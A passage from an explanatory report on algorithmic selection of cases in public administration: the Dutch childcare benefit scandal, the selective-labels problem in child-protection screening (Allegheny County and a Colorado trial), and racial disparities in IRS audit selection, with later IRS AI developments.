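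The team used nationality more crudely than the model did. In January 2014 Toeslagen received a tip about false tax deductions involving 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, it retrieved data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including more than 6,000 who had applied for childcare benefit. Its quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later Toeslagen retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian applicants after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again. It judged 246 of them risky and decided to summon them to a counter by letter.

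The tax authority says it never used the risk model to choose CAF cases. Staff did sometimes look up the scores of parents in a case to see whether many were high. The tax authority's claim deserves some caution because it made false statements in 2017. But the data protection authority also describes cases as starting with tips, so the model seems to have added to suspicions that staff already had.

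Both routes were ruinous because Toeslagen read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove that all the costs had been paid was entitled to no benefit at all. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld that reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law allowed a proportionate outcome. Until then, a parent who went to court could win on the facts but had little hope of overturning the rule.

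The official inquiries concentrated on these human and legal causes. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency and found it disproportionately harsh. A government advisory committee later concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and crossed them. The parliamentary inquiry of December 2020, titled *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the tax authority, the legislators who had written such a strict law, and the administrative courts that had failed to protect parents from it. It was the data protection authority that examined the model in detail, and its remit was the use of nationality rather than the causes of the affair.

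Amnesty International calls the algorithm a "small but important" part of the scandal and says that not all the harm came from the discrimination it describes. It differs from the official account mainly over race. The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality but said it did not have enough evidence of racial discrimination. It had not found that Toeslagen aimed to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or that such a distinction was a foreseeable result. Amnesty argues that treating foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud amounts to ethnic discrimination, and it calls the practice racial profiling. The government replied that the algorithm processed no data on race or ethnicity, and that the authority had not shown that officials ended anyone's benefits because of nationality.

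The authority's more cautious conclusion seems better supported for the model alone. The model treated a Dutch citizen of Turkish descent as Dutch and raised the score of a German, so its indicator was a poor measure of ethnicity. Amnesty's case is stronger for the group investigations, where Dutch citizens could come under scrutiny because of a second nationality, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted in its decision to impose the fine. Amnesty also reports that officials described families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

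Amnesty is also right that the government's second reply does not answer the objection. An official could handle every selected application in the same way and still do more harm to foreign parents, because the model selected more of them. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a €300 shortfall would still have cost the parents who were checked a year's benefit.

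## Judging a selection model when unexamined cases have no known outcome

Toeslagen could not know what officials would have found in the applications it paid without checking. This problem, known as selective labels, makes it hard for any authority to tell a good selection model from a bad one. Researchers have studied it closely at child-protection hotlines in the United States, where staff called screeners choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

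American agencies handle about four million such reports a year and cannot visit every family (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2025). Screeners have only minutes to decide whether a report should be investigated, and if they decide against it, the family may never learn that anyone reported them. Using California records for 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated. An agency therefore cannot assume that a child was safe when a report went uninvestigated. The figure is not a count of mistakes, though, because some of those children may have been safe when the earlier report came in.

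### What a hit rate leaves out

For each report, let Y be 1 if an investigation would confirm harm and 0 if it would not. Let D be 1 if staff investigate and 0 if they do not. The agency sees Y only when D = 1. The share of all reports that involve harm is

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | D=1) × P(D=1) + P(Y=1 | D=0) × P(D=0)

where P(Y=1 | D=1) is the probability of harm among investigated reports, which is the hit rate. The agency knows the hit rate and the share of reports it investigates. It does not know P(Y=1 | D=0), the rate of harm among the reports it set aside.

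Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports, investigates 1% of them and confirms harm in 40% of those. The confirmed cases make up 0.4% of all reports (0.40 × 0.01). The rate of harm among the uninvestigated 99% could be anything from 0 to 100%, so those reports could add between 0 and 99 percentage points. The overall rate of harm is then between 0.4% and 99.4%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the agency needs information or assumptions from outside its investigation files to rule them out.

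Two invented agencies can have the same hit rate and very different results:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports investigated | 100 | 100 |
| Harm confirmed | 40 | 40 |
| Harm missed | 60 | 1,960 |
| Share of harmful reports found | 40% | 2% |

An agency's hit rate can improve while it misses more harmed children. If Agency A investigated only its 50 highest-scoring reports and confirmed harm in 30 of them, its hit rate would rise from 40% to 60%, but it would miss ten more cases of harm.

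*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) described the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients they already suspect of having it, so a screening method evaluated only on those patients can look better or worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to examine a representative sample of all cases, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes that evaluators rarely have one.

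### What a model learns from selected cases

The missing outcomes affect training as well as testing. An agency wants its model to estimate P(Y=1 | X), the probability of harm (Y=1) given the information on record about a family (X). But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on investigated reports estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the probability of harm given the same information among families that a screener had considered worth investigating (D=1).

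The difference matters most when screeners know things that aren't in the data. Suppose they investigate reports of dirty clothing only when the caller sounds frightened. The caller's tone is not in the database, so the model learns only that reports of dirty clothing often lead to confirmed harm. It will then score reports from calmer callers too high.

A standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that staff seldom select. If staff investigate one in ten reports of a certain kind, each investigated report counts ten times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for recovering exact answers: among cases with the same recorded information, selected and unselected cases must carry the same risk, and every kind of case must have a real chance of selection. When staff act on information outside the record,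 the method gives only a range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the second condition, which statisticians call positivity or overlap, rarely holds. No one investigates the reports that screeners find easiest to dismiss, so there are no outcomes to weight. The model has to extrapolate to these reports from ones that screeners found more worrying.

Retraining a selection model on newly selected cases can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a model with one adjustable weight that accepts only one type of applicant. All the accepted applicants turn out well, so retraining on them pushes the weight to the highest value allowed, however far that is from the right one, and they provide no evidence that would correct the error.

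### Contraction, or using differences between decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a test called contraction. It relies on some people selecting more cases than others, so it does not require guessing the missing outcomes.

Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 bail cases, and the court assigns cases at random, so both get a similar mix of defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 fail to appear. To test a model, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 releases, because they know whether each of those defendants appeared. They remove the 100 people with the highest risk scores from the model, as if it had detained them. This contracts the group to 800, the same number as the strict judge released. If 50 of the 100 removed defendants had failed to appear, 85 failures remain, compared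 with the strict judge's 100, so the model did better than the strict judge at selecting whom else to detain.

At a hotline, the agency learns the outcome only when a screener opens an investigation, so the screener who opens the most is the equivalent of the lenient judge. Suppose this screener investigates 600 of 1,000 reports and confirms harm in 180, while a colleague investigates 400 of another 1,000 and confirms harm in 140. Researchers rank the 600 investigated reports by the model's score and keep the top 400. If those include 160 confirmed cases, that is 20 more than the colleague found with the same number of investigations. Because random assignment gives both screeners about the same number of harmful reports, the model's selection also misses about 20 fewer, even though nobody knows the total.

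The comparison requires reports to be assigned to screeners at random. If supervisors send the most worrying reports to the busiest screener, that screener will confirm more harm whether or not the model is any good. Screeners must also differ in how many reports they open, and the one who opens the most needs enough cases to give a stable result. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams made the decisions together and their membership did not vary randomly from day to day, so simply comparing teams would not have met these conditions.

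Even when the conditions hold, contraction cannot test a model on the 400 reports that the busiest screener left unopened, some of which the model might have chosen. The test therefore measures how well the model narrows down that screener's choices. It is more informative about the model alone when the model and the screener would mostly dismiss the same reports.

Contraction needs screeners who differ in how many reports they open, and fully automated selection removes that variation. If one model applies one threshold to every report, reports below the threshold have no chance of being investigated. Toeslagen's monthly checks could have helped it compare ways of choosing 50 applications from the top 100, but they gave it no information about the application ranked 101st. Making staff more consistent also reduces the variation, though less than full automation does. An authority that automates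 selection can restore the missing information by examining some cases at random.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Variation between screeners can also narrow the bounds on the overall rate of harm. In the hotline example, the busiest screener confirmed harm in 18% of all reports received and left 40% unopened, so the overall rate is between 18% and 58%. The colleague's figures alone would give a range of 14% to 74%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops such bounds by treating the assignment of cases to decision-makers as a natural experiment. Its lower bound comes from the most lenient decision-maker, the one who reveals the most outcomes.

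Another assumption narrows the range further. Suppose the busiest screener opens every report the colleague would open, plus 200 more. Those extra 200 contain 40 harmful reports, a rate of 20%. If screeners open the most worrying reports first, the rate among the remaining 400 should be no higher than 20%, so they should contain at most 80 harmful reports. The overall rate would then be between 18% and 26%. This range would be wrong if screeners tended to overlook a particularly dangerous kind of case.

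Economists have estimated what would happen if a decision-maker selected everyone. They have applied this method to New York City's bail judges, whose cases arrive in a nearly random order. They track how misconduct rates change as judges release more people, then use the trend to estimate the average risk for all defendants, including those in jail. With separate estimates for Black and white defendants, they can check whether an algorithm treats the two groups differently when their potential for misconduct is the same, and adjust it if it does. The estimate is more reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone, because it then requires less extrapolation.

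Researchers can also use an overall rate of harm from another source. If a survey showed that 2% of the 10,000 reports in the earlier example involved harm, that would be 200 reports. Staff found 40 of them, so they missed 160, or about 1.6% of the reports they did not investigate. A statistical model can estimate the unknown outcomes by combining such a rate with the known outcomes and an assumption about how staff choose, for example that they choose the riskiest reports except where a few known features bias their judgment. For child maltreatment, however, a reliable outside rate is hard to find because many incidents never come to anyone's attention.

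### Learning from cases on which staff agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using staff decisions where outcomes are missing. If experienced screeners would almost always dismiss a certain kind of report, the method treats dismissal as the correct decision.

They tested this on 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, made to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. They used the first report for each child and trained a model to predict whether a screener would investigate. This task has no missing labels, because the county records every screening decision. They then labelled the uninvestigated reports with less than a 5% predicted chance of investigation as cases that would not lead to a child's placement outside the home. Finally, they trained the risk model on these reports and the investigated ones together.

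The extra labels made little difference to overall performance on the real data. Screeners seldom agreed strongly enough for the method to add many reports, and the ordinary model already gave low scores to those it did add. The researchers then altered the data so that screeners confidently and correctly dismissed many more reports. On this altered data, a model trained only on investigated reports did poorly on the dismissed ones. Testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal the problem, so an authority that judges its model by its hit rate could miss it too.

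The method's weakness is that staff may agree because they share a prejudice or a mistaken belief. The method would then train the model on their mistake and count the model as correct for repeating it. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise this risk and leave it for later work. The follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), reports good results in simulations that include some kinds of shared bias, but cautions that learning from agreement is not always desirable. It also finds that hotline staff respond to risks that the models' target does not fully capture. A screener who dismisses a high-scoring report or investigates a low-scoring one may be considering a danger other than removal from home.

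Experts can also judge cases whose outcomes will never be known. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients when treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates a model against known outcomes where they exist and against experts' guesses elsewhere, and keeps the two sets of results separate. A child-protection agency could similarly ask experienced investigators to review dismissed reports. The investigators might find obvious mistakes, but they would have only the same limited information as the screeners.

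### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. The county must investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. It may dismiss other reports, which mainly allege neglect. The tool helps screeners decide which of these other reports to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years.

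*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the model, which uses birth records and a family's history with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. It does not use race as a predictor. It scores each child in the household from 1 to 20, and the screener normally sees the highest score. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener instead sees a high-risk notice, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. If all the scores are below 11 and no child is under 12, the screener sees a recommendation to dismiss the report but can investigate without a supervisor's approval.

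A person therefore considers every report, unlike in benefit systems that pay unselected claims automatically. But families cannot check the tool's part in the decision, because the county does not show the scores to them or their lawyers, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center website.

Removal from home is an imperfect measure of harm because it depends on what investigators and judges do. The county does not show investigators the score, which at least keeps it from directly influencing the outcome the model predicts. Removal records also show only part of what happened after staff dismissed a report. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied discretionary reports made between 2010 and September 2019, of which staff investigated 44%. A removal followed within three months in 9.2% of the investigated reports and 5.4% of all reports. These figures imply a removal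 rate of a little over 2% among dismissed reports. Dismissed reports therefore made up roughly a quarter of all reports followed by a removal. The authorities presumably returned to many of those families because someone reported them again. A harmed child whom nobody reported again would not appear in these figures.

Staff did not always follow the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and others, which found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced. But when a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores for a time, screeners were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases. This is good evidence that human review can catch some errors, but it does not show that screeners caught all of them. The screeners could consult the county records behind the scores, whereas the Dutch officials who checked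 childcare benefit applications did not know which indicators had produced a high score.

The tool's effect on racial disparity has been more contentious. Just over half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although Black people make up 13.5% of its population. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county said that a 2022 Associated Press article on the issue contained several inaccuracies. Critics had reason to worry that a model trained on past child-protection records would repeat past discrimination.

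Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed instead. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. The researchers calculated risk scores for these earlier reports retrospectively, and the gap between reports with the same score was 6 points. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points. The change was concentrated among high-scoring reports, where the high-risk notice makes investigation the default. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

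Every screener began using the tool at the same time, so the screening result comes from comparing reports before and after its introduction. Another reform that affected Black and white families differently could have produced part of the change. For removals, the researchers also used abuse reports as a comparison group, which the county had to investigate with or without the tool, and got similar results. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, lead the wider research programme on such tools, so replication by researchers outside it would be valuable.

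The study also reports that false positives and false negatives became less common for both Black and white children. It defines these errors by later removals, so selective labels still affect the result. If staff dismiss a report and nobody contacts the agency about the child again, the dismissal counts as correct even if the child suffered harm. The narrower gap in investigations is therefore more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

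Allegheny County has since helped other jurisdictions explore similar tools. A model may perform differently in a new place because the families there are different, and the missing outcomes make this hard to detect. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes a way to test a model before deployment when both problems occur together. The method is designed for selection that depends on recorded features, so it could not reliably test a model where screeners act on something they heard in the call.

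### The randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties by comparing what happened to children when staff could and could not see its score. They measured harm through hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigates a family. This let them include children whose reports staff had dismissed.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of households, but not for the others, they could see a score from 1 to 20 based on the predicted risk of removal within two years. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was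 available.

The researchers built an index from six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including visits for injuries, exposure to drugs and conditions that proper care might have prevented. They began counting visits 30 days after a child entered the trial so that they would not mistake medical care arranged by the agency for a sign of harm.

Children in the group with visible scores had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than the control group (p = 0.046). Injury-related visits fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child to about 0.13, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index was 60% lower than in the control group (p = 0.004). The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index or the comparison of the worst 1%. None of the six was individually significant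 at the 5% level. The results all suggest less harm, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Among children whose reports the teams dismissed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams could see the score, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, so the difference suggests that the teams left fewer children in danger uninvestigated, which a hit rate cannot show. The share of visited children found to have injuries also rose, from 6% to about 11%. The total number of investigations did not rise, so the teams seem to have chosen better.

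Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but their notes referred more often to family structure and to changes over time. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and so let staff focus more on the current allegation, which the model did not use. They cannot rule out that seeing any score at all reminded staff to consider the family's past. Either way, the trial measured the effect of giving people a score, which a test of the model's predictions alone would not have revealed.

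The findings on race are much weaker. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and this gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in that comparison may have had as few as 23. Differences in harm between demographic groups also appeared to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

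The law did not allow a third group in which the model alone made the decisions, because some allegations require an investigation whatever the score. The researchers therefore estimated how such a system would have performed if it had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children, about the same share as the teams did. Where the model and the control-group teams would have made the same choice, the researchers used the outcome in the hospital records. Where only the teams would have investigated, they assumed in the model's favour that leaving the child alone would have done no extra harm. Where only the model would have investigated, no visit had taken place, so they tried a range of possible benefits from one. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with access to the score did slightly better than this favourable estimate for the model alone, but the difference was not statistically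 significant.

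## How the US tax agency chooses whom to audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 190 individual tax returns for 2014. Like a child-protection hotline, it learns little about the cases it leaves alone. But it audits a small random sample through its National Research Program, which gives researchers some idea of what its usual selection misses. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record race. They used the random audits to investigate this gap. The team included researchers from the IRS and the Treasury, and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in 2025.

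### How a return reaches an auditor

The Discriminant Function (DIF), a score for how promising a tax return looks for audit, dates from 1969. The IRS derives DIF from random audits and sends the highest-scoring returns for screening first, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). About 29% of the field audits that the IRS's small-business and self-employed division closed in 2023 began this way.

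A high DIF score does not identify what is wrong with a return. Employees called classifiers used to read each one and decide which items to audit, if any, and what kind of auditor to assign. IRS managers told the inspector general that different classifiers reached different results on the same returns. A model now does this work for individual returns. It estimates what each line should contain, compares the estimate with what the taxpayer reported, and passes the three most suspicious items to an examiner, who may ignore them or add others. The change freed 14 classifiers to carry out audits, which the IRS expects to yield about $26 million a year in extra tax assessments.

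A similar model picks out unusual returns from companies with assets between $10 million and $250 million, but human classifiers still judge the risk, without seeing the model's scores. Hiding the scores should reduce the confirmation bias that Bolt feared among British visa officers.

The IRS usually uses another method to choose which claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) to audit. The credit supplements low earnings, and claimants can receive it even if they owe no income tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to someone with three or more children. The claimant must have a qualifying family relationship to each child and live with the child for more than half the year. A system called the Dependent Database checks claims against rules and risk scores, using tax returns and custody, birth and prison records. It selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited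 for 2014, and no examiner reviewed its choices during selection.

About 19% of taxpayers claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) in 2014, but in recent years EITC returns have accounted for 40% or more of individual audits. Elzayn and colleagues trace this to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted heavier enforcement so that House Republicans would preserve the credit's funding. Improper payments are a real problem, at about a quarter of all EITC payments, and many observers blame the credit's complicated rules.

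### Correspondence audits and frozen refunds

The IRS conducted 94% of its 2014 audits of EITC claimants by post. In a correspondence audit, it asks the taxpayer by letter for documents, such as proof that a child lived at the claimant's address. About two-thirds of EITC audits start before the IRS has paid the refund, which it then holds until the audit ends. For a low-income family, the refund may be a large part of the year's income.

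If no reply arrives by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the claim. A parent who has moved and never sees the letter can lose the credit, just as someone who claimed a nonexistent child would. Claimants can appeal within the IRS or go to court, but poorer households may have trouble understanding the notice, getting the records or finding expert help. Elzayn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

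Black taxpayers more often fail to reply to correspondence audits, and a missing reply does not necessarily mean that the claim was wrong. An audit also costs the IRS least to close when the taxpayer does not reply. Counting every disallowed credit as a detected error would therefore make selection look more accurate than it is, as may happen with Britain's Housing Benefit reviews.

### Estimating a racial gap without data on race

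To study audits by race, the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group (an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents) to estimate the probability, b, that the taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the audit gap in two ways.

The first method weights each return by b. If Y is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers is

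Σ(b × Y) / Σb

and the rate for everyone else uses 1 − b in place of b. A taxpayer with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This blurs the two groups. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same b.

The second method fits a straight line to the audit rate against b and estimates the gap as the difference between the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1. It overstates the gap if the audit rate rises with b even among people of the same race, which could happen if the names and neighbourhoods that raise b are also associated with lower incomes.

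The researchers checked both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. The conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants, so the true gap for each group should lie between the two estimates.

The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others for tax year 2014, according to the lower estimate from data on 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as others. The gap among people who did not claim the credit was much smaller, at 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. The results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

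Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but in the researchers' main breakdown this explains only 20% to 21% of the overall gap in audit rates. Unequal audit rates among claimants explain 70% to 73%, though other ways of dividing the gap give figures from 32% to 83%. The gap was widest, at more than four percentage points, among unmarried men who claimed dependants.

The researchers found that the IRS had audited Black EITC claimants more often than other EITC claimants at every level of underreported tax, so larger errors by Black claimants do not explain the gap either. Deliberate discrimination by staff is also an unlikely cause, because software selected most of these returns without using race.

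### How the target decides who is selected

A model's target, the quantity it predicts, can produce such a gap even if every prediction is correct. Suppose the IRS has time to audit only one of two EITC claimants. One is a warehouse worker who helps raise her partner's two children and claims the credit for them, but does not qualify because the couple are not married. The other is a self-employed builder who hides most of his income, which makes him look poor enough for the credit.

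| | Overclaimed credit | Other unpaid tax | Total underreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Builder | $2,500 | $11,500 | $14,000 |

If the IRS ranks the warehouse worker and the builder by overclaimed credit, it audits the worker. If it ranks them by total underreported tax, it audits the builder, who owes nearly three times as much. More accurate predictions would not change either choice, because both rankings already use the correct figures.

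Elzayn and colleagues made the same comparison with real returns. They took EITC claimants from nearly 72,000 random audits for 2010 to 2014, treated them as the whole population of claimants, and selected 1.45% of them, the IRS's audit rate for EITC returns. They tried each target twice, first with the errors the random audits had found and then with predictions from a machine-learning model. The model used largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns.

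| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Total underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

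Selecting returns by overclaimed credits produced a gap in the same direction as the IRS's, while selecting them by total underreported tax reversed it. When selection relied on predictions, as the IRS's must in practice, targeting total underreported tax also found about 70% more underreported tax per return. The share of selected returns with any underreported tax would not have revealed this advantage, because it was 89% when selecting for predicted credit errors and 90% when selecting for predicted total underreporting.

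The two targets lead to different people because claimants make different kinds of mistake. The largest sums come from people with business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit, and this group is disproportionately non-Black. A claimant can overclaim no more than the full credit but can hide any amount of income. Errors about dependants are more common among Black claimants. Random audits found such errors on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others', using the method that gives the lower estimate of the audit gap. Lower marriage rates probably contribute, because an unmarried partner like the warehouse worker cannot claim a child she helps to support.

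The IRS keeps its formulas secret, and its policy limited what the researchers could disclose about them, but there is good evidence that it targets credit errors. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits, and the simulated credit model produced almost the same gap as real audits.

The target does not explain the whole gap, because selecting on known credit errors produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in practice. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. The researchers found that the Dependent Database was less accurate for some racial groups than others at identifying people who had wrongly claimed a child. Birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were also more likely to lack the father's details, which could make a genuine father look like an ineligible claimant. That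 would fit the wide gap among unmarried men with dependants.

### The cost of changing the target

The IRS spends an average of $23 to audit a return that claims the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) and has no substantial business income, and $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income. If the IRS chose which of these returns to audit by total underreported tax, the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then cost about $345 instead of $33, but would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax.

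Choosing audits for total underreporting is worthwhile if the IRS can hire more examiners, but the case is weaker on a fixed budget. On the study's averages, credit-focused audits find about $150 in overclaimed credits per dollar spent, while audits chosen for total underreporting find about $30 in tax. The comparison is rough, but it gives an agency short of money a reason to keep sending cheap letters to poor claimants. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term.

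A smaller change could still narrow the gap. When the researchers kept the current share of audits for returns with substantial business income and changed only the target, the simulation selected fewer Black claimants than the IRS does now. Congress sets the credit rules and the agency's budget, but it does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors.

The study cites a 2023 letter from the IRS commissioner to Senator Ron Wyden about audit disparities. It also reports that the IRS planned to study whether it could check more business income and deductions by post, which would make those audits cheaper.

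The audit gap is better established than the benefits of any particular reform. The simulations do not account for how audits deter other taxpayers, the value of not auditing honest people, or the limits of what an examiner can verify by mail. The study compares Black taxpayers only with everyone else, so it does not measure gaps for other racial or ethnic groups. For higher earners, whose selection may involve more human judgment, the researchers could not rule out that staff treated Black taxpayers differently.

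### The inspector general's report of May 2025

The Treasury's inspector general found that the IRS could not readily show whether its newer selection models worked better than the methods they replaced. An older system for choosing mid-sized companies had performed poorly. From 2015 to 2018, nearly half of its audits left the tax bill unchanged. The IRS began using the anomaly model for some of these companies in March 2021, but the division responsible had no specific data on how those audits turned out.

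The newer models learn patterns from current returns and do not always use audit results. TIGTA recommended feeding those results back, for example by dropping an item from the model's suggestions if it rarely leads to a tax adjustment. Because of selective labels, this would not reveal what the models miss. TIGTA also suggested that the IRS track the items examiners add on their own initiative, which would help more because these items show what the model overlooked on a selected return.

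One way to find errors on unselected returns is to review a sample of them. The IRS told the inspector general that it was doing this with large partnership returns that another model had rated as free of risk. That model had helped select 82 partnerships for audit from a potential population of 1,617. The 82 partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion.

The IRS also piloted a model for selecting individual returns. The model would have produced more tax per hour of audit work, but more of its audits would have left the tax bill unchanged. Whether managers favour it may therefore depend on how they weigh revenue against sparing compliant taxpayers. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model when the inspector general reported. The agency agreed with all three of the report's recommendations, but said its plans to feed back results and monitor performance depended on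 staffing.

### Lost staff and an incomplete inventory

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, says that between January and May 2025 the IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. The team that oversees AI use lost more than three-quarters of its staff. One official said the IRS might never deploy a model for prioritising returns because it might not have enough people to carry out the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training and updating models, especially after a change in tax law.

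The IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of these, 43 concerned tax compliance or fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The IRS withheld 65 of the 126 from the public because it had marked them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Even the internal list left out tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information, and GAO found that 62 entries had at least one quality problem.

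One entry covered a tool that the IRS developed to help select returns for research audits. Two other divisions had begun using it to choose returns for risk-based audits, but the IRS still listed all three uses together. GAO wanted separate entries because a tool can carry different risks when staff apply it to different taxpayers. The IRS disagreed, saying the uses had a similar goal, but it accepted all eight of GAO's formal recommendations.

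### Palantir's pilot and later developments in 2026

The IRS is also testing a case-selection tool from the data-analysis company Palantir. FindLaw identifies the tool as the Selection and Analytic Platform, or SNAP. It is meant to find the "highest-value" cases for audits, debt collection and possible criminal investigation. The agency paid $1.8 million in 2025 to improve it, according to *AI's potential to increase IRS audits raises expectations and fears*, a Don't Mess With Taxes blog post about documents that WIRED obtained.

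Other contracts suggest a larger commitment. The contract database HigherGov lists a six-month case-selection pilot from January 2025 worth up to $1.8 million and a July case-selection order worth up to $2.4 million. It also lists a separate SNAP order whose maximum value rose from $7.9 million to $11.8 million. IRS criminal investigators have used a different Palantir platform since 2018, according to The Intercept (2026).

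The definition of "value" could greatly affect whom the Palantir tool selects. If value means tax recovered per audit, the tool may favour cases like the builder's. Measuring tax recovered per dollar of staff time instead could send examiners back to cheap checks on low-income claimants.

The pressure to save staff time has continued. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. In *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, Heckman (2026) reported in October that the agency had hired more than 4,000 people during the year but that its headcount had barely changed.

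*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some of them. A September report by the inspector general looked at the records for five high-impact uses and found no testing documents for four. According to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), managers said staff had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use as of November 2026.

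That month an IRS official described a pilot that would extend automation beyond selection (Bracken, 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*). The official said an AI agent would read a taxpayer's response, summarise it and "build a case" before an employee made the decision. The official gave no date for deployment.

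## Random audits as a check on risk-based selection

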